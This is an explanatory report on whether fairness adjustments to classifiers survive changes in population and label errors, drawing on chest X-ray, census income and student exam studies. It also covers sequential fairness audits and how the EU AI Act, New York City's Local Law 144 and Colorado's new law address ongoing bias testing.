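In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives. Some alternatives gave more weight to underrepresented groups or to the group with the worst results. Others trained the network to keep a second model from predicting the patient's age, sex or race from its internal representation of the image. Fairness meant an equal rate of missed disease across groups, which is equal opportunity for ill patients.

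The adjustments worked on new X-rays from the same hospital. Networks trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some of the adjustments closed this gap with little loss of accuracy.

They then applied all the networks to five collections from other hospitals, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute, they measured the correlation between the networks' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and only weakly positive in three more. Accuracy in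 Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere much more consistently.

In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Stanford, with no fairness adjustment, to recognise images with no sign of disease. At Stanford, the rate at which it declared ill patients healthy was 0.1 percentage points lower for women than for men. In Boston, it was 3.2 points higher for women. The rate had risen for both groups, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

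A hospital that has no data from the new site could choose, among networks with good accuracy in Boston, one whose internal representation contains the least information about the patient's demographic group. Averaged over 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and attribute, networks chosen this way had smaller gaps elsewhere than those with the smallest gap in Boston. The published p-values, some below $10^{-90}$, overstate the certainty, because they appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, a number the researchers chose.

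### Income predictions in other states

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced Folktables, a software package that turns US census surveys into prediction tasks. One task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, which Chen and colleagues used to compare their bounds with real changes. Ding and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to achieve demographic parity between White and Black people. This worked well when the population stayed the same. Across the whole country, it reduced the gap in the rate of positive predictions from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%.

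Ding and colleagues then adjusted classifiers in one state and applied them in the other 49. The gap varied substantially from state to state, and a classifier that satisfied demographic parity in its original state could violate it elsewhere. But when they adjusted a national classifier on 2014 data and applied it to each year up to 2018, the gap hardly changed, though accuracy fell slightly.

They leave open the reason for this contrast. One possible reason comes from the algebra, which shows that demographic parity carries over when each group keeps its mix of features. In Chen and colleagues' tests, features were the main difference between states but not between years. An institution that stays in one place may therefore keep demographic parity for some years. There is less reason to expect this of equal opportunity, which also depends on how features relate to the label.

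*Retiring Adult* also casts doubt on the older Adult dataset, which supplied much of the evidence for the methods in earlier sections. Its positive label is an income above $50,000 in 1994, which only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women had. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other cut-offs and found that enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A method's apparent success on Adult therefore depends partly on the choice of income cut-off.

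More data does not by itself close gaps in true positive rates between groups. A classifier with no fairness adjustment had a gap between White and Black people of 11.5 percentage points on 49,531 records from 1994, and 14.8 points on about 1.6 million records from 2018.

### Two labels for the same people

The four cases provide little evidence about label error, because nobody had a second, better label for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2022) describe a dataset with both kinds of label, the student records on which Adriaensen and colleagues tested their method. They treated the annotators' guesses as the biased label and each student's exam result as the fair one, since every student had a chance to show their ability in the exam. The *ABCFair* benchmark uses data on the same students.

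*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) reports that some interventions that do well in the usual tests do not do well on the exam results. To see how this can happen, suppose 80 of 100 boys and 80 of 100 girls pass the exam. The annotators correctly identify the 80 girls but expect only 60 of the 80 boys to pass.

| Classifier | Errors by the guesses | Equal opportunity gap by the guesses | Errors by the exam | Equal opportunity gap by the exam |
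|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Identifies everyone who passes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who used the guesses as labels would find both classifiers fair and judge the first more accurate, although it misses a quarter of the boys who pass. By demographic parity, only the second classifier is fair, whichever label the tester uses, but it would still appear less accurate when tested on the guesses.

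Adriaensen and colleagues got similar results whether they measured fairness by acceptance rates or by equalized odds. Their method fell further short of the ideal on these students than in simulations, probably because the annotators had other biases that the method's program did not describe.

The mistakes in this dataset are real human judgements, but the researchers had primed the annotators to make them, and the exam may also be biased. In her thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) argues that researchers should judge an intervention by how well it predicts fair labels after training on biased ones, because a single fairness measure is not enough.

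### When diagnostic habits differ between places

A second hospital can differ from the first in its patients and in how its doctors make diagnoses. In the records, a difference in diagnostic habits can look exactly like concept shift.

In the earlier example, a new drug reduced the number of ill patients among the 440 in group B with many risk factors from 320 to 220. Suppose instead that all 320 are still ill, but doctors at the new hospital miss 100 of them. The files are identical in both cases, but the classifier's true positive rate is 220/300, or 0.73, with the drug and still 320/400, or 0.80, with the missed diagnoses. Retraining on the new files would be right if the drug caused the change, but if doctors missed diagnoses, it would teach the classifier to underestimate the risk of patients whose illness doctors already miss.

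The X-ray collections may contain differences of this kind. Yang and colleagues report that the label "no finding" applies to 39.8% of the Boston images but 10.0% of the Stanford ones. Stanford's patients may have been more seriously ill, or the two collections may have used the label differently, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. What a group record means can also change. In the skin-condition data, clinicians recorded the sex of most patients in the United States, while patients in Colombia reported their own.

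### When only some people's outcomes are known

Institutions often learn the outcome only for people they have selected. Amsterdam's training data, for example, covered only people the city had investigated. Researchers call such data selective labels. Selective labels undermine both assumptions, because the label is missing for everyone else and the people with labels differ from those the institution will use the classifier on.

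Selective labels can also make an audit meaningless. Suppose a hospital fully examines only the patients its classifier flags, and no one else receives a diagnosis. Every diagnosed patient was flagged, so the observed true positive rate is 1 in each group and the observed equal opportunity gap is zero, however many ill patients the classifier misses.

*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes exploration, in which the institution accepts some people it would otherwise reject in order to learn their outcomes. A bank would make some loans that it expects to lose money on, and a welfare office would investigate some people it has no particular reason to suspect.

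### Both failures in one hospital

Suppose some ill patients in group B see a doctor regularly and others rarely do. The classifier flags 85% of the ill regular visitors but 45% of the ill rare visitors, whose files contain less information. Doctors diagnose all ill regular visitors and a random 20% of ill rare visitors. In group A, the classifier flags 80% of ill patients and doctors diagnose everyone who is ill. Rare visitors make up 10% of the ill patients in group B in the old town and 50% in the new one.

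| Group B, per 1,000 ill patients | Old town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 765 + 45 = 810 | 425 + 225 = 650 |
| With a diagnosis | 900 + 20 = 920 | 500 + 100 = 600 |
| With a diagnosis and flagged | 765 + 9 = 774 | 425 + 45 = 470 |
| Real true positive rate | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Observed true positive rate | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Real gap between the groups | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Observed gap between the groups | 0.04 | 0.02 |

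In each sum, the first number refers to regular visitors and the second to rare ones.

Suppose the hospital tolerates a gap of 0.05. The classifier passes an audit on the old town's files, both with the original labels and after specialists re-examine the patients and correct every label. It also passes on the new town's files, where the observed gap is smaller than in the old town. The real gap in the new town is 0.15, but the hospital can find this only with correct labels from that town.

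The two failures reinforce each other because the classifier and the doctors miss the same kind of patient. As those patients become more common, the real true positive rate falls, but most of the patients who cause the fall are left out of the calculation. The error in group B's observed rate grows from 0.03 to 0.13. A hospital that measured the label error in the old town and assumed it would stay the same would be badly wrong.

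The hospital's own decisions also affect the next year's labels. Suppose the new town's hospital starts to examine every flagged patient fully and finds all the illness among them. For every 1,000 ill patients in group B, all 225 flagged rare visitors now get a diagnosis, while only 55 of the 275 unflagged ones do, as before. Group B then has 780 diagnosed patients, 650 of them flagged, so the observed true positive rate rises from 0.78 to 0.83. This is higher than group A's 0.80, although the classifier has not changed and still misses 35% of the ill patients in group B. If the hospital retrains on these files, most of the ill patients the classifier missed will count as healthy, and the new classifier will tend to repeat the old one's decisions.

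### Studies of both problems together

Few studies examine wrong labels and a changed population together. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) come close by comparing label bias with several kinds of selection bias. They measure how each affects a classifier's performance, the evaluation of that performance and the methods meant to correct the bias. They start from real datasets with little discrimination, treat these as models of a fair world, and add controlled amounts of bias. They therefore have a trusted label for every person, but they also chose the form the bias takes.

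*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch), a benchmark of how label errors affect fairness and robustness, notes that existing research mostly examines random errors. In the two-town example, the errors are concentrated among the patients the classifier also tends to miss, so a test with purely random errors would not reproduce the problem. Testing for the problem on natural data would require trusted labels from both the old and the new population. The student dataset has trusted labels but does not follow a classifier from one population to another, and the studies of hospitals and states compare populations but lack a second label for each person.

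## How can fairness be checked after deployment, and what does the law require?

In the two-town example, only correct labels from the new town revealed the real gap of 0.15. A hospital therefore has to keep collecting evidence while it uses its classifier and test that evidence repeatedly, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single use.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose a classifier has no fairness gap, and the hospital tests each month's new data at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in a year ($1-0.95^{12}$) and 95% in five years. If the hospital instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the tests share data, so their false alarms tend to occur together. The chance of at least one still reaches about 19% after ten tests and keeps growing.

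One valid correction halves the allowed chance of a false alarm each month, from 2.5% in the first month to 1.25% in the second. By the twelfth month, that chance is only about 1 in 82,000, so the test will miss all but very large gaps.

Common tools do little about this problem. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), AIF360 and Fairlearn evaluate a classifier at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert if that window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. If the true gap is at the edge of the range, false alarms accumulate as more windows are checked.

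### A test that can run every day

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the separate tests with a single running total. They imagine a sceptic who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the classifier is unfair. For equal opportunity, the procedure is:

1. Take the next ill patient from each group.
2. Before seeing the two decisions, the sceptic chooses a stake $\lambda$ between −0.5 and 0.5. If the classifier flags only the patient in group A, her money is multiplied by $1+\lambda$. If it flags only the patient in group B, her money is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. Otherwise it stays the same.
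3. If her money reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm, stop and declare the classifier unfair. For $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 20 units.

If the true positive rates are equal, the bet is fair, so her expected money stays at 1 unit whatever stakes she chooses. By Ville's inequality, she then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the chance were higher, she could stop on reaching 20 and expect to end with more than 1 unit, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit covers all future days together, so the hospital can check her total as often as it likes.

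If the true positive rates are 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B, the classifier flags only the group A patient in 24% of pairs and only the group B patient in 14%. With a constant stake of 0.2, the sceptic reaches 20 after about 240 pairs on average. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, even the best constant stake takes about 840 pairs. The actual method takes longer because it must estimate the best stake from earlier results.

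Chugg and colleagues prove that for a gap $\Delta$ the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}.$$

With the constants in their proof, the limit is about 456,000 pairs for a gap of 5 percentage points. The theorem therefore shows how the wait grows as the gap shrinks, but it is not useful for planning an audit.

A hospital that tolerates a gap of up to $\varepsilon$ can subtract $\varepsilon$ from the difference in each pair and run two bets, one in each direction. It stops when the money in either bet reaches 40. The stakes here must not be negative. With a stake of −0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 and no gap at all, the sceptic's expected money would grow by 0.5% per pair, and a fair classifier would eventually fail. The paper's description allows negative stakes, so an auditor who followed it literally would lose the guarantee.

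In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared the bet with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch. Without a correction, the repeated test raised far too many false alarms, and in the few cases where it detected a gap sooner than the bet did, its false alarm rate was roughly one half or more. With the halving correction, it was usually slower than the bet.

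The bet can also detect a gap that appears later, for example because the population has changed. However, if the classifier was fair for a long time before the gap appeared, the proof does not rule out an equally long wait before the bet detects it.

A CUSUM monitor avoids this delay by discarding old evidence of fairness. In the version that Roy and colleagues built for clinical risk models, each window covers 1,200 patients. The monitor subtracts the usual equalized odds gap and an allowance of 0.005 from the window's gap, then adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold of at least 0.15. With a threshold of 0.15, if the gap rises by 0.05 and stays there, the total grows by 0.045 per window and triggers the alarm in the fourth. Unlike the bet, a CUSUM monitor will eventually give a false alarm, so the hospital must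 decide how often it can accept one.

### How long detection takes

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports detection times for a test that can either flag a classifier as unfair or clear it. The test compares how well the data fit a fairness gap above the tolerance with how well they fit one within it. It stops when the evidence is strong enough either way, or after 4,000 people. The stopping thresholds come from a simpler test, so the method has no exact limit on its error rates.

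In audits of classifiers that predict income, the groups were men and women and the tolerance was 5 percentage points. For a classifier with a 17-point gap in acceptance rates, the test needed 191 people on average over 20 runs. For one with a 9-point gap, it needed 2,349, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. Gaps in true positive rates were even harder to detect. With gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, 80% and 70% of runs were inconclusive, respectively.

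The usual sample-size formula helps to explain these results. Suppose the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.75, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a single test at the 5% level. The number of ill patients it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

At a base rate of 0.4, this requires about 2,700 patients per group. At a base rate of 2%, it requires about 54,500.

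Showing that a gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points can take many more ill patients. A one-sided test needs about 900 per group if the real gap is 10 points and about 21,800 if it is 6 points. An audit with a realistic budget will often be inconclusive when the real gap is near the tolerance.

### What the hospital can measure without labels

The hospital can calculate some rates long before others, provided it knows each patient's group:

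| Rate | Whose true labels it requires | When the hospital can calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Nobody's | Immediately |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged patients' | After it has examined them |
| True and false positive rates | Flagged and unflagged patients' | After it has also examined a sample of unflagged patients |

Acceptance rates are quick to monitor, but they can miss a concept shift such as the one caused by the new drug. They also change when base rates change, even if error rates stay equal. An alarm based on them therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove unfairness.

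Labels can take years to arrive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of loans, where a lender must wait to see who defaults. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) applies a monitor of equalized odds to the COMPAS data and accepts that it gives no verdict for the first two years, reasoning that institutions use such tools for a long time. The tool would still score defendants during those two years, before the monitor could show whether the scores satisfy equalized odds.

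An institution may never get labels for the people it rejects. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes how lenders often use reject inference, which fills this gap by predicting the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. These predictions can be misleading if the model that makes them was trained only on accepted applicants.

### Random audits of rejected cases

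A random audit uses observations instead of predictions. The example hospital could fully examine every flagged patient and a random tenth of the others. In a group where 560 of every 1,000 patients have no flag and 80 of these are ill, the audit would examine 56 of the 560 and find about 8 who are ill. Each of the 8 represents ten patients, so the hospital would estimate that 80 patients without a flag are ill. Since 320 flagged patients are ill, the estimated true positive rate is 320/(320 + 80), or 0.80.

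Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap, the hospital needs about 22,000 patients per group, eight times as many as it would need if it examined everyone. But only about 1,200 patients in each group need a random examination, so the main drawback is the longer wait. Chugg and colleagues' test can also use such a sample if the auditor knows each person's chance of selection, but its bets must then be smaller and it takes longer.

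The examination must also be more reliable than routine diagnosis, because a monitor that relies on diagnoses like those in the two-town example will miss the real gap however long it runs. Monitoring uses data from the people the hospital now serves, so it does not have to assume that the population stays the same, but it still needs correct labels.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. None of the duties described here apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

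Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025). The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty look stricter than it is.

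A dataset can be free of errors and still record the wrong quantity, as when costs of care stood in for illness in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Another part of Article 10 addresses this problem more directly by requiring providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A provider that used cost as its label would have to write down that cost represents need, but the article does not require anyone to check this against a second measurement.

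Article 10 also requires the data to reflect the geographical and other conditions in which people will use the system, so training on Boston patients for use in another country would need justification. This duty concerns the intended setting but does not require a new test whenever that setting changes.

Two provisions address how a system's decisions affect later data. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs, according to Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an online copy of the original text. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of biased feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. A fixed classifier can also create such a loop, as when the new town's hospital fully examined only flagged patients.

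Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring continued fairness testing. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use that data to assess whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not name a fairness criterion, a tolerance or a frequency. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these duties applies.

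Technical standards are meant to supply more of the detail. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, expects the first choice for showing compliance to be two European standards, EN 18283 on managing bias and EN 18284 on dataset quality.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much more specific. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

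The auditor calculates the share of candidates selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

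Audit data normally come from real use of the tool. Employers may pool their data, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely on data from others. If there is too little real data for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain the choice. An audit can therefore describe applicants quite unlike the employer's own.

Impact ratios require no labels, so label errors cannot distort them. But without labels, the audit cannot show whether the tool rejects qualified people more often in one group. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one of their income classifiers to satisfy demographic parity. Its acceptance rates for men and women differed by only 0.4 percentage points, so an audit of selection rates would have shown almost no disparity, but its true positive rates differed by 32 points.

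A base-rate shift can have the opposite effect. Suppose an employer uses a classifier with the example hospital's error rates, and the share of qualified applicants in group B rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Group B's selection rate rises from 0.44 to 0.56, so group A's impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.79. The tool appears to have become biased against group A, although qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of being selected. The law requires a new audit every year, but it does not require an earlier one if the applicants change.

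### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement in May. A lawsuit by x.AI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave its starting date as 1 January 2027.

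Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. It does not require anyone to test a system for bias, before or after release. Institutions must tell people that they use automated technology and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the part it played. People can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, which the institution must provide where commercially reasonable.

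People have a right to correct facts used in a decision about them, but not the wrong labels in other people's old records that were used to train the classifier. Human reviews can reveal individual mistakes, but only for people who request one, so they cannot replace a random audit. Developers must tell their customers about important updates to a system, but they have no such duty when only the population changes.

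Even in Colorado, the law would mostly not apply to the example hospital, because the new act exempts most health care organisations except for their employment decisions and some duties to inform patients. State laws against discrimination still apply to everyone, and complying with the act is no defence against them. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding.

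### Yearly audits or continuous monitoring

A fixed yearly audit like New York's is cheap, lets the auditor choose the sample size in advance, and lets the public compare results between employers and years. It can also be more reliable than a sequential test, which can stop early. For the two classifiers with acceptance gaps of about 9 points, Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that testing a fixed sample of 4,000 people gave the correct result in 95% to 100% of runs. Their sequential test did so in 70% to 75% of runs, and the rest ended undecided.

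The main objection to a yearly audit is that it can leave a new gap undetected for almost a year. The owner may also update the classifier the day after the audit, so that the published result describes a classifier no longer in use. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* calculates how much data an auditor needs in this situation and examines which updates preserve demographic parity.

An auditor can instead compare the old and new versions on the same labelled people, but the result may be less certain than it looks. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) simulated such comparisons with 1,250 observations per reporting period. In one setting, intervals that should have contained the true change in the gap 95% of the time did so 92% of the time with one common method of calculating them and 85% with another.

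An institution can use both approaches. It can monitor acceptance rates every day, examine a random sample of rejected cases throughout the year, and publish the results on a fixed date. A sequential test lets it check the evidence between publications without raising the chance of a false alarm.
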